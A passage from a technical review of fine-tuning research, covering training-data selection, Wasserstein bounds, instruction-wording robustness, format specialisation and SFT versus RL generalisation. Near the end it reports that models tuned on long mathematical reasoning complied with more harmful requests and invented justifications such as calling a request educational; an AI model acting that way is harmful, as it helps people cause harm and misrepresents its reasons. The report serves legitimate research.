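Nayak and colleagues next trained on budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, with three runs for each setting. Under the round-robin rule, selection by gradients gave the lowest loss on every task, while selection by embeddings or hidden states sometimes gave a higher loss than random selection. A larger budget did not always lower the loss on the target examples, and sometimes raised it.

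The scores were more mixed. Selecting data by gradients worked best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while selecting by hidden states worked best on GSM8K. Random selection often did worse than the targeted methods at small budgets but caught up as the budget grew, and it was competitive on Codex at larger budgets.

Results also depended on the rule for choosing examples. Xia and colleagues had ranked candidates by their highest similarity to any part of the target. This rule did poorly on three of the five tasks, perhaps because most of the selected examples resembled the same few target examples. Round-robin selection, which picks a candidate for each target example in turn, tended to do best when few examples were selected. When more were selected, methods based on optimal transport, the calculation behind Wasserstein distance, had a modest advantage.

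Gradients also selected shorter texts than embeddings or hidden states did, despite the cosine correction. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer texts helped the latter two perform competitively at larger budgets. If so, some of the difference between representations is due to text length rather than closeness to the target.

They repeated the experiments with four newer models: Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. Gradient distance still tracked the loss, but its link with scores weakened on BBH and Codex for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which were pretrained for much longer relative to their size. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 scored higher before tuning on the selected data than after. Qwen3 may have had little left to learn from the pool, or its pretraining data may have contained the test.

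The ranking of the methods changed when the researchers used a different pool, 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, the newer collection behind Olmo 3. Embeddings and hidden states often matched or beat gradients on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, but gradients still led on TyDiQA. No selection rule was best overall, and random selection was again competitive at larger budgets. A well-curated pool may contain so few bad examples that avoiding them helps little.

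Random selection is also a strong baseline when there is no particular target. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pools of 52,000 to 100,000 examples to compare selectors meant to improve general ability. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10,000 random examples gave a better average score than the whole pool in all three cases, in one case 66.8 against 64.0. A selector that beats training on the whole pool may therefore do so because it uses less data. For Llama 3 8B, the whole pool beat the random sample every time, so this effect depends on the model.

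The gradients used to select data can come from a different model than the one being tuned. When Nayak and colleagues computed them with two versions of SmolLM with 135 million weights each, the selected data matched or beat randomly selected data on every task. Data selected with Pythia, a model of similar size, did no better than random on several tasks. It is unclear what makes a small model a good substitute.

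### What the Wasserstein bounds require

Nayak and colleagues also proved two theorems about selection. Let $L_S$, $L_Q$ and $L_T$ be the average losses on the selected subset, the target examples and the test set, and let $W_1$ be the Wasserstein distance between two of these sets. The first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$L_T(\theta_S)\le W_1(S,Q)+W_1(Q,T)+L_S(\theta_S)+\zeta\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{c'}\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tilde\lambda.$$

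The terms have the following meanings:

- $W_1(S,Q)$ is the distance that selection methods try to reduce.
- $W_1(Q,T)$ is the distance between the target examples and the test. It is large if the shop's 20 chats are untypical, and selection can't change it.
- $L_S(\theta_S)$ is the loss on the selected data after training. Noisy or contradictory examples make it large.
- $\zeta=B^{-1/2}+2|Q|^{-1/2}+|T|^{-1/2}$ accounts for the limited size of the three sets, where $B$ is the budget. The constant $c'$ can be any number below $\sqrt2$.
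- $\tilde\lambda$ is the lowest value of $L_S+2L_Q+L_T$ that training on any subset of size $B$ could reach. It is large if the pool lacks the skills that the target requires.

The theorem gives a reason to prefer close data, but the training loss and $\tilde\lambda$ also depend on the chosen subset. Moving to a closer subset can therefore raise the bound if the new examples are noisier.

The size term is large for target sets as small as those in the experiments. For GSM8K, with 8 target examples and 1,319 test problems, it is about 1.6 at a budget of 500 and $\delta=0.05$. Raising the budget to 10,000 lowers it only to 1.5, because nearly all of it comes from having so few target examples.

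The theorem also requires at least $N_0\,\delta^{-(d'+2)}$ target examples, where $N_0$ is an unspecified constant and $d'$ is greater than the number of dimensions in the representation. With $\delta=0.05$, a one-dimensional representation would require more than $8{,}000\,N_0$ target examples. The gradient representations have 8,192 dimensions and so require more than $10^{10{,}000}N_0$, but the experiments had at most 81 target examples.

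The assumptions about the loss don't fit language models either. The loss must have the form $|y-f(x)|^q$ and be convex, which requires $q$ to be at least 1. It must also obey the triangle inequality, which means the loss between two values can't exceed the sum of their losses to any third value. This requires $q$ to be at most 1, so only the absolute error qualifies. Absolute error suits predicting a number such as a temperature, but not predicting the next word.

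The log-loss used in fine-tuning does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose three distributions give "yes" a probability of 50%, 10% and 1%. Using the 1% distribution to predict data from the 50% distribution gives an average loss of 2.31 nats. The average loss is 1.20 nats when the 10% distribution predicts data from the 50% distribution, and 0.47 nats when the 1% distribution predicts data from the 10% distribution. The triangle inequality requires these two losses to add up to at least 2.31 nats, but their sum is 1.67. The theorem also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, and log-loss has none.

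The second theorem limits how much better the closest possible subset $S^*$ can be than a random sample $R$ of the same size:

$$L_T(\theta_R)-L_T(\theta_{S^*})\le C\Big(C_d\Delta B^{-1/d}+\Delta\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2B}}+W_1(D,Q)+W_1(S^*,Q)\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the pool, $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between two of its examples, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The first two terms limit how far a random sample can be from the pool as a whole. The third is the distance from the pool to the target examples, and the last is the distance that remains after the best selection. The constant $C_d$ depends only on $d$, while $C$ depends on how sensitive the loss is to the weights and the data.

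Nayak and colleagues use this theorem to explain why random selection catches up, since the first two terms shrink as the budget grows. But with 8,192 dimensions, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers $B^{-1/d}$ by only 0.04%. They note that the gradients may vary in far fewer dimensions, which would make $B^{-1/d}$ fall faster.

But the last two terms don't shrink. If the budget equals the whole pool, $S^*$ is the pool and a large random sample is nearly the same data, so the losses should be almost equal. The bound still allows them to differ by an amount proportional to twice the distance between the pool and the target. Random selection catching up is therefore consistent with the bound but doesn't follow from it.

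This theorem assumes strong convexity, meaning that the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss can't have this shape. Swapping two of the network's internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs, so if one setting of the weights has the lowest loss, the other does too.

Both theorems also assume that the trained model has the lowest possible loss on the selected data. In the experiments, a pretrained model was trained for two passes, and much of its ability came from pretraining, which the bounds leave out. The theorems describe how selection could work in a simpler setting, so the evidence for close data has to come from the experiments.

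### Perplexity as a rival predictor

A model's familiarity with the training text may matter more than the text's similarity to the target task. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 base models of around 7 billion weights on ten datasets, mostly using 1,000 examples from each. They did 1,070 training runs and tested the resulting models on 12 benchmarks.

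Across many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model led to larger gains. The average length of the examples correlated only modestly with gains. Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark, measured with a standard language model, had a correlation of 0.112 with gains, which was not statistically significant.

The subject of the data still matters. Mathematics datasets gave the largest gains on mathematics tests, and Magicoder, a programming dataset, helped with programming. But Alpaca and UltraChat, two general collections, improved most scores, while the FLAN data lowered most of them. The exception was Natural Questions, a test of factual questions whose training set was part of the FLAN data.

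The perplexity finding is a correlation across only ten datasets, which differ in many other ways. For instance, examples from the knowledge part of FLAN average about 22 words, while UltraChat's average nearly 400. Another shared trait of FLAN's data, such as terse answers, could cause both their high perplexity and their poor results. Separating these explanations requires changing how familiar the responses are to the model while keeping the questions the same, as experiments with responses that suit the model do.

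The amount of data made little difference. Models trained on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over those trained on 1,000.

### Label balance and response length

Two datasets about the same subject can have opposite effects on the same target. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, used LoRA to tune Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets, with 10,000 examples from each, and tested every version on all the tasks. The table shows the accuracy of some versions on GSM8K and on labelling reviews from three sources.

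| Tuned on | GSM8K | Flipkart reviews | Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% | 63.6% | 31.8% | 51.5% |
| Goat (arithmetic) | 13.4% | 57.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Magicoder (programming) | 19.2% | 70.9% | 28.1% | 51.2% |
| MNLI (whether one text implies another) | 9.3% | 5.9% | 37.7% | 53.5% |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.6% | 92.7% | 38.7% | 77.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 13.0% | 40.0% | 61.3% | 69.1% |
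| IMDB reviews | 12.8% | 85.6% | 31.4% | 91.5% |

Training on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on Flipkart reviews by more than 23 percentage points, although both are product reviews. Training on comments labelled as toxic or harmless raised accuracy on Flipkart to 83.9%. The Amazon reviews are spread evenly across five star ratings, whereas the Flipkart reviews have three labels and 81% are positive.

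The score of 5.9% after training on MNLI is far worse than guessing. "Neutral" is one of MNLI's three labels, and a model that labeled every Flipkart review neutral would be right about 5% of the time. The model had probably learned to give this label by default and could still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

Krishna and colleagues tested label balance directly by raising the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data to 50%. Accuracy on IMDB's film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, even though IMDB is also evenly balanced. The tuned model called too many reviews negative. The researchers suggest that it had learned to treat length as a sign of a negative review, since negative reviews tend to be longer than positive ones on Flipkart but not on IMDB. If so, balancing the labels strengthened a biased feature.

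They also report that balancing raised accuracy on the toxicity task from 39.1% to 50.1%. However, their main table gives 49.1% for the model trained on the original data, which would make the gain only one percentage point.

Response length may explain some of the results on mathematics. Programming data raised GSM8K scores by 9.4 points, while Goat's arithmetic problems raised them by only 3.6. Goat's answers are very short, whereas the programming answers are closer in length to worked solutions of word problems. Models tuned on one kind of generation task also tended to write answers of intermediate length on another. But the two datasets differ in much more than length, and the researchers did not vary length alone.

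General measures of similarity did not predict the gains on GSM8K. MNLI was very similar to the mathematics data in style and meaning, but fine-tuning on it did not improve the score. Fine-tuning on Flipkart reviews, which were dissimilar, raised it by 4.8 points. Krishna and colleagues argue that classification data make a model better at parsing sentences. They also found that the tuned models were less likely to stop before finishing a solution, which could raise a score as low as 9.8% even if the models got no better at arithmetic.

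In a further test, models trained on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels did about as well on other tasks as models trained with correct ones. This is weak evidence that labels don't matter, because both kinds of model scored below 50% on IMDB, where guessing would get half the answers right.

### Optimal transport in 2026

Newer selection methods try to match the whole set of target examples. If 70% of the shop's chats are about delivery and 30% are about refunds, the average gradient is closer to those of the delivery chats, and a method that ranks candidates against this average may select few refund examples. Optimal transport requires every target example to receive an equal share of the total weight, so some of that weight has to come from candidates that resemble the refund chats.

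Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSelect*, combine this idea with a penalty for redundancy. A language model generates new training examples for the target task, and EvoSelect decides which to keep:

1. A small model with 500 million weights computes a compressed gradient for each generated example and each target example.
2. Every generated example starts with the same weight.
3. For each one, the algorithm calculates how much extra weight on it would raise the transport cost, and how many similar examples already have weight. It puts the two numbers on the same scale and adds them.
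4. It multiplies the example's weight by $e^{-0.1g}$, where $g$ is that sum, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. An example with $g=-1$ gains about 10% before rescaling, and one with $g=1$ loses about 10%.
5. After 10 or 20 rounds, it keeps the 20% or 50% of examples with the most weight.

Training then treats the chosen examples equally. The final subset therefore need not be the one with the lowest transport cost.

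The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on data generated by a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family and tested it on ten question-answering benchmarks in science, common sense and medicine. They ran two rounds of generating data, selecting from it and training. The table shows their results averaged over the three subjects and both rounds.

| Selection method | 20% of the data | 50% of the data |
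|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity alone | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Random | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| EvoSelect | 62.3% | 62.5% |

The model scored 60.9% both before tuning and after training on all the generated data. EvoSelect beat random selection by about half a point with 20% of the data kept and by 1.5 points with 50% kept. At 20%, random selection scored higher on two of the six subject averages.

These margins are small compared with the noise in a single benchmark score. OpenBookQA, one of the ten benchmarks, has 500 test questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Averaging over benchmarks reduces the noise, and EvoSelect's lead in 10 of 12 subject averages suggests a real but modest benefit. Gradient similarity alone uses neither the transport step nor the redundancy penalty, so comparing EvoSelect with it can't show which of the two is responsible.

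Li and colleagues found that the advantage over random selection grew with the budget, whereas Nayak and colleagues saw it shrink. This may be because Li and colleagues generated every candidate for the target task, so even a random sample was fairly close to it. Their experiment resembles the one that divided the closest band into ten, where distance made little difference to scores. In such a pool, avoiding near-copies may matter more than getting closer to the task.

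Distance to the target also can't show whether a generated answer is true. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) check this separately in their cybersecurity method, described in *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning*. They compare the claims in each generated answer with databases of known software flaws and attacks, and they filter the data before applying optimal transport to gradients.

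Gradient distance is the best-supported predictor of loss on the target examples, and it predicted loss across the models and pools that Nayak and colleagues tried. It is most useful as a guide to test scores when the pool is varied, the developer selects perhaps a few thousand examples at most, and the model still has something to learn from the pool. Distance between embeddings or hidden states doesn't reliably predict either loss or scores, although data chosen with them sometimes produce the better model. A developer who selects data with any of these measures should compare the result with a random sample of the same size and with the untuned model, since each has beaten targeted selection in some of these experiments.

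## Experiments on instruction wording and output format

Researchers can change the instructions, the answers or the rules of the task, in training or at test time, rather than the choice of training examples. A model that scores just as well after training on instructions stripped of their meaning didn't need that meaning to reach its score. If a model fails when only the wording changes, it has learned something tied to the wording.

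### Training without task definitions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS and tested it on 119 unseen tasks. Each prompt contained a task definition, worked examples and an input. In some runs, they cut the definition down to the permitted labels. For example, a paragraph about choosing the sentence that makes a story implausible became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, they removed the definition entirely. Models trained and tested this way scored almost the same as models given full definitions, with 10 to 800 training examples per task.

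In other runs, they kept the definition but replaced the worked example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. With up to 50 training examples per task, the final scores were again almost the same as with correct ones. With 200, correct worked examples gave a slight advantage.

The tuned models did use worked examples at test time. Wrong examples lowered every model's score, most on analogies such as "soda is to can as water is to what". In the runs with shortened definitions, each prompt kept two correct examples, from which a model could often work out the task. These runs therefore show only that the definitions added little to the examples, not that a model could succeed without knowing what the task was.

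In their best-known result, Kung and Peng compared a tuned model with random guessing on classification tasks. Before tuning, the model gave a permitted label only 27% of the time and the correct answer 12.78% of the time. Training on one example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6%, so the whole improvement could have come from learning to answer with one of the labels.

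This argument works only for very small training sets. With 200 examples per task the model scored 52%, more than nine points above guessing, so it must have learned something besides the list of labels. Format could still explain much of the rise from 12.78% to 52%, since guessing alone accounts for about three quarters of it. An average equal to guessing also doesn't prove that the model guessed, because it might have done better than chance on some tasks and worse on others.

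Format errors can also reverse a comparison between models. Kung and Peng found that T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0% on the same classification tasks, while their own model, trained on 10 examples per task, scored 44.3%. But only 65% of T0's answers were permitted labels. When they forced both models to choose from the permitted labels, T0 scored 51.3% and their own model scored 47.1%.

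Training a larger model gave a similar result. LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 59.2% on classification after training with full definitions and 56.6% after training with shortened ones. Alpaca, which had been tuned on other data, relied on definitions more. Without them, its word-overlap score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. A definition probably matters more when the permitted answers don't reveal the task.

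### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

A model could ignore much of an instruction's meaning and still be sensitive to its wording. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions for what the paper counts as over 80 tasks. The main comparison was between these new instructions and ones from the models' own tuning data, on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 14 tasks from BIG-Bench Lite, a varied set of tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from familiar to new wording.

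| Model | MMLU | Yes-or-no tasks | Tasks with several labels | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

The last column also includes a group of question-answering tasks. The paper's text gives an average loss of over five points, but the average for the five models in its results is 3.8. The effect varied widely, from almost no change in scores on MMLU to Alpaca 7B losing about half its accuracy on tasks with several labels. Larger versions of Flan-T5, with up to 11 billion weights, were no less sensitive than small ones.

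Some of this loss may have occurred because the students' instructions were less clear than the originals, but another test by Sun and colleagues makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. They gave Flan-T5 11B familiar instructions for the wrong task, chosen so that the answer would have the same form. For example, when the task was to identify a sentence's language, the wrong instruction asked for the category that four words belong to. On average over seven datasets, the model did better with these wrong instructions than with correct instructions with new wording. It seems to have used the instruction mainly to determine what kind of answer to give, and worked out the task itself from the question and its options.

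The 2024 version of the study, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measures how far the model's internal state under a new instruction is from its state under the nearest familiar one. Greater distance was only weakly associated with larger losses (p = 0.08).

That version also tests two remedies. One was to train the model further on paraphrases written by GPT-4. This lowered Flan-T5 3B's score on BIG-Bench Lite from 51.9 to 42.3 with new wording and from 56.1 to 48.2 with familiar wording. Further training on a small sample had apparently damaged the model in general, so the result is poor evidence against training on paraphrases.

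The other remedy kept the model's weights fixed and trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the text like extra words. The loss included a KL divergence penalty for giving different predictions under two phrasings of the same instruction. This raised the score on instructions with new wording to 53.7 for Flan-T5 and from 42.9 to 46.6 for Alpaca 7B. Training a soft prompt on the paraphrases without the penalty barely improved the score.

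### Format specialisation

Models can become fixed on one form of answer as well as one form of instruction. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, call this format specialisation. They tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a dataset whose answers are all "True" or "False". They then asked it trivia questions, with one solved question in each prompt. After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of the trivia questions. After 500 steps, it also gave one of those answers to over 99% of requests for a German translation.

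A calculation suggests why this happens so early. If the untuned model gives the correct word, "True", a probability of 0.001, its loss on that word is 6.9. If it learns only that the answer is always "True" or "False", each with probability 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7. Learning which of the two is correct can lower the loss only by the remaining 0.7, so about 90% of the possible reduction comes from learning the format.

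Wang and colleagues measured this order directly. They shuffled the RTE labels at random, so a model could learn the format from the shuffled data but not how to judge whether one text implies another. At the start of training, the gradients on the real and shuffled data had a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400, the similarity was about 0.2.

Their remedy, called ProMoT, tries to keep the format out of the model's weights:

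1. Freeze the model and train a soft prompt on the task. Because the format comes first and a soft prompt can store little, it should absorb mostly format.
2. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place, and train the model's weights. The loss now gives them little reason to learn the format again.
3. Keep the soft prompt for requests in the same format as the tuning task, and remove it for all others.

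The table shows scores on RTE itself and on three other tests with one solved example in the prompt. The summarization scores measure word overlap with a reference summary.

| Test | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning on RTE | Two-stage tuning on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Web Questions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

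The order of the stages is essential. The TriviaQA score was 0.8 when the researchers trained the soft prompt and the weights together, and also 0.8 when they used a fixed random soft prompt. It was almost zero when they added a solved RTE example, written in ordinary words, to every training input.

The two-stage results show that a model can learn RTE without losing its ability to answer trivia questions. They don't prove that the model tuned in the ordinary way still had the answers, because the two methods produce different weights. Two-stage tuning also doesn't preserve every ability. After mT5 was tuned this way on English-to-French translation, it got much better at translating English into German (4.0 to 15.5) and Romanian (1.8 to 18.5), but its TriviaQA score fell from 17.6 to 13.6 and its XSum score from 6.4 to 1.5.

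Training on more varied answers reduced some of the damage. After ordinary tuning on RTE and English–French translation together, the model scored 15.8 on TriviaQA, close to its original score. But its XSum score stayed near zero at 0.4, and it scored 0.9 on translation into German, well below the untuned model, so training on two forms of answer evidently doesn't enable a model to use a third.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found a similar failure in Llama 2 7B. Models tuned on classification usually failed at writing summaries and questions, while models tuned on writing mostly kept their ability to classify. The scoring may exaggerate this contrast, because a model could fail by answering in the wrong form only on the writing tasks. For classification, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the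 permitted labels.

### New rules for a card game and a navigation task

Unlike the experiments on wording, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) changes instructions in a way that also changes the right answer. It compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL). In this version of RL, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely, without anyone supplying a correct response to copy.

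One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24, using each once. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model was trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and tested on relative ones such as "slightly left".

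The researchers used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads both text and images. They gave it some SFT, then continued from the resulting model with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation for each. The table gives success rates in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation, both under the new rule.

| Test under the new rule | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
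| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More SFT lowered every score, while RL raised them all. The same happened when the images changed but the rule stayed the same. Training on New York routes with RL raised a model's score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more SFT lowered it from 16.7% to 11.1%.

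The conclusion that SFT memorises and RL generalises goes further than these results support. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a low score under a new rule doesn't measure copying, because a model that played the old game very well and ignored the new rule would get the same score. RL's gain on the card game was also small, from 11.5% to 15.0%, and it depended on letting the model revise its answer after a message from the checking program. The gain under the new rule was 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.48 points with one.

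RL failed in every run that started from the base model, because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. Initial SFT fixed this by teaching the model the output format. But if SFT went on too long, the RL that followed could not restore performance under the new rule.

### Fixed prompts, varied prompts and worked reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the failure to the training prompts. Using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they kept the card game but replaced navigation with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The moves were always called up, down, left and right in training, but the test prompt renamed them, for instance as A, B, C and D.

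After ordinary SFT on answers alone, both models scored zero with the renamed moves. To find out why, the researchers left the new names in the prompt but scored the replies by the old ones. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, close to their results on the original puzzle. They could still solve Sokoban but were ignoring the instruction to use the new names. Llama behaved the same way in the card game, where it scored 68% by the old rule. Qwen scored 1% by the old rule and about 24% on two new ones, so something else must explain its failures in that game.

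The models could fit the training data without using the instruction, as with a tuning set in which every request asks for JSON in the same words.

Lin and colleagues therefore varied the instructions. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the names of the moves with four random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. In the card game, they trained on several values for the face cards, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. Separately, they tried training on worked reasoning, in which the reasoning steps come before the answer. The table shows Qwen's success rates. The RL runs began with a short period of SFT on worked reasoning.

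| Test | Answers only | Varied prompts | Worked reasoning | Both | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, moves called A to D | 0% | 92% | 73% | 97% | 76% |
| Sokoban, moves called by odd symbols | 0% | 84% | 22% | 100% | 55% |
| Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | 19% | 9% | 28% | 40% | 10% |
| Cards, J, Q and K count as 5 | 23% | 71% | 90% | 93% | 80% |
| Cards, J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13 | 6% | 7% | 86% | 89% | 80% |
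| Cards, some numbers from 14 to 19 | 2% | 3% | 80% | 84% | 69% |
| Five cards instead of four | 0% | 1% | 26% | 29% | 22% |

Varied prompts fixed failures in which the model could already do the task but had stopped using the instruction. Renamed moves are the clearest case. Face cards worth 5 or 7 are another, because the model had been trained on sums with numbers of that size.

Varied prompts did not fix the failures on tasks harder than the training puzzles. Puzzles with five cards or with numbers from 14 to 19 remained nearly impossible, and Qwen's score on the larger Sokoban grid with two boxes even fell. More surprisingly, varied prompts did not help with the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Qwen scored 7% on it and Llama 6%. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures in the earlier study, but their own results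 for this rule contradict that. The test changes both the rule and the numbers, so even a model that follows the new rule perfectly must do arithmetic with numbers that were not in its training data.

Training on worked reasoning fixed most of the arithmetic failures and raised the score on that rule to 86%. In the card game, it also made varied prompts nearly unnecessary, perhaps because a worked solution tends to start by turning the cards into numbers. It was a poor substitute for varied prompts in Sokoban, where Llama scored 32% with moves called A to D after training on worked reasoning alone, and 95% after training on both worked reasoning and varied prompts.

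The worked reasoning used for SFT came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, with the wrong solutions filtered out. The results show that a model can learn a flexible method by copying good solutions, so the SFT loss itself doesn't force a model to ignore new rules, but they don't show that developers could have obtained such solutions without RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places. Llama reached only 43% on the ordinary Sokoban puzzle after RL, against 99% after SFT on worked reasoning. The researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average over these same tests, which overstates the performance of any method whose scores rise and then collapse.

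The kind of variation in instructions matters too. If a developer writes the card game's instructions in 50 ways that all say a jack counts as 10, a model can still answer correctly without using them. Lin and colleagues changed what the instruction meant, so the right answer depended on it. *DELIA*'s rewordings all specify the same output format, so a model has less need to use them. They may stop it from depending on one phrase, as Sun and colleagues would want, without training it to respond differently when the request changes.

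*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise treats the gap between the two methods as partly due to data, and filters the SFT data used to train vision-language models to narrow it.

### Training length, data and model strength

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) study when SFT on worked reasoning carries over from one subject to another. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers, and tested them on mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. Their results qualify the claim that SFT only memorises, but they don't repeat the test behind that claim, which used a new rule in a card game rather than a new subject.

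After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved greatly at mathematics and much less, or not at all, in other subjects, which matches earlier studies. With more passes, scores in several of those other subjects fell at first, then rose to end above the base model's. The table shows this model's results under different training schedules and types of data. Every run from the second row down used 640 weight updates.

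| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Programming | GPQA (science) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| All problems, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| An eighth of the problems, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| All problems, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
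| The same problems, short human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game, with reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The runs in the second and third rows processed the same number of examples in total, so repetition helped more than variety here. After one pass, mathematics training seemed to harm instruction following, but after eight passes over all the problems, instruction following had improved. Training can also go on too long. With 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased, scores dropped broadly, including in mathematics.

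The data mattered as much as the schedule. Training on short human solutions to the same problems lowered every score in the table. Ren and colleagues attribute this to quality, since some of these solutions skip steps. Another possible explanation is that the better solutions came from a larger model in the same family as the one being trained, and responses closer to what a model would already produce may do less damage.

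The number game resembles the card game that Chu and colleagues used. The model combines given numbers to reach a target, and the solutions involve trying combinations, checking them and backtracking. Training on the game raised Qwen3-14B's score on GPQA, a science benchmark, by about nine points, although the game contains no science. The model probably learned a way of searching and checking that is useful for other tasks. However, the training lowered its instruction-following score by three points.

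Some of the gains over a base model could come from fitting the output format, the problem Kung and Peng raised. The run without reasoning helps separate format fitting from other gains, because it uses the same problems and final answers and should teach the answer format equally well. Qwen3-14B gained about four points on GPQA from that run and 19 from the run with reasoning, so the format of the final answer explains little of the larger gain. The problem is more serious for weaker base models. InternLM2.5-20B started at 20.9% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of its rise to 41.4% probably came from giving answers the scoring program could read.

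Whether the reasoning helped depended on the model's strength. In the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse. The smallest model kept writing long solutions without becoming more accurate, which suggests that it had copied the style of the reasoning. Size was not the only factor. The number game raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 76.8% to 87.6%, but raised the larger InternLM model's score only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

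After training on mathematics with long reasoning, all three main models also complied with more harmful requests, and much more so than after training on the same problems without the reasoning. Qwen3-14B often generated justifications for complying, such as that a request was educational. A detector based on set phrases found such justifications in 67.3% of its replies after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before training.

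Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is the better method, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and RL depends heavily on how the reward is set up. The SFT model also learned from a larger model's solutions, while the RL model generated its own.

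## Incidental patterns found by tests and inside the model

Researchers found biased features in the experiments with renamed moves and new card values because they knew in advance which rule to change. A developer with an ordinary tuning set has to find the features first, by searching the data, testing the tuned model in situations similar to those in the data, or comparing the model's internal activity before and after tuning.

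### Editing the data until a feature is uninformative

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, start from the data. They measure how much a feature helps to predict the answer by its information gain,

$$\mathrm{IG}(Y,B)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid B),$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $B$ is the value of the feature and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The gain is zero when the probability of each answer is the same for every value of the feature.

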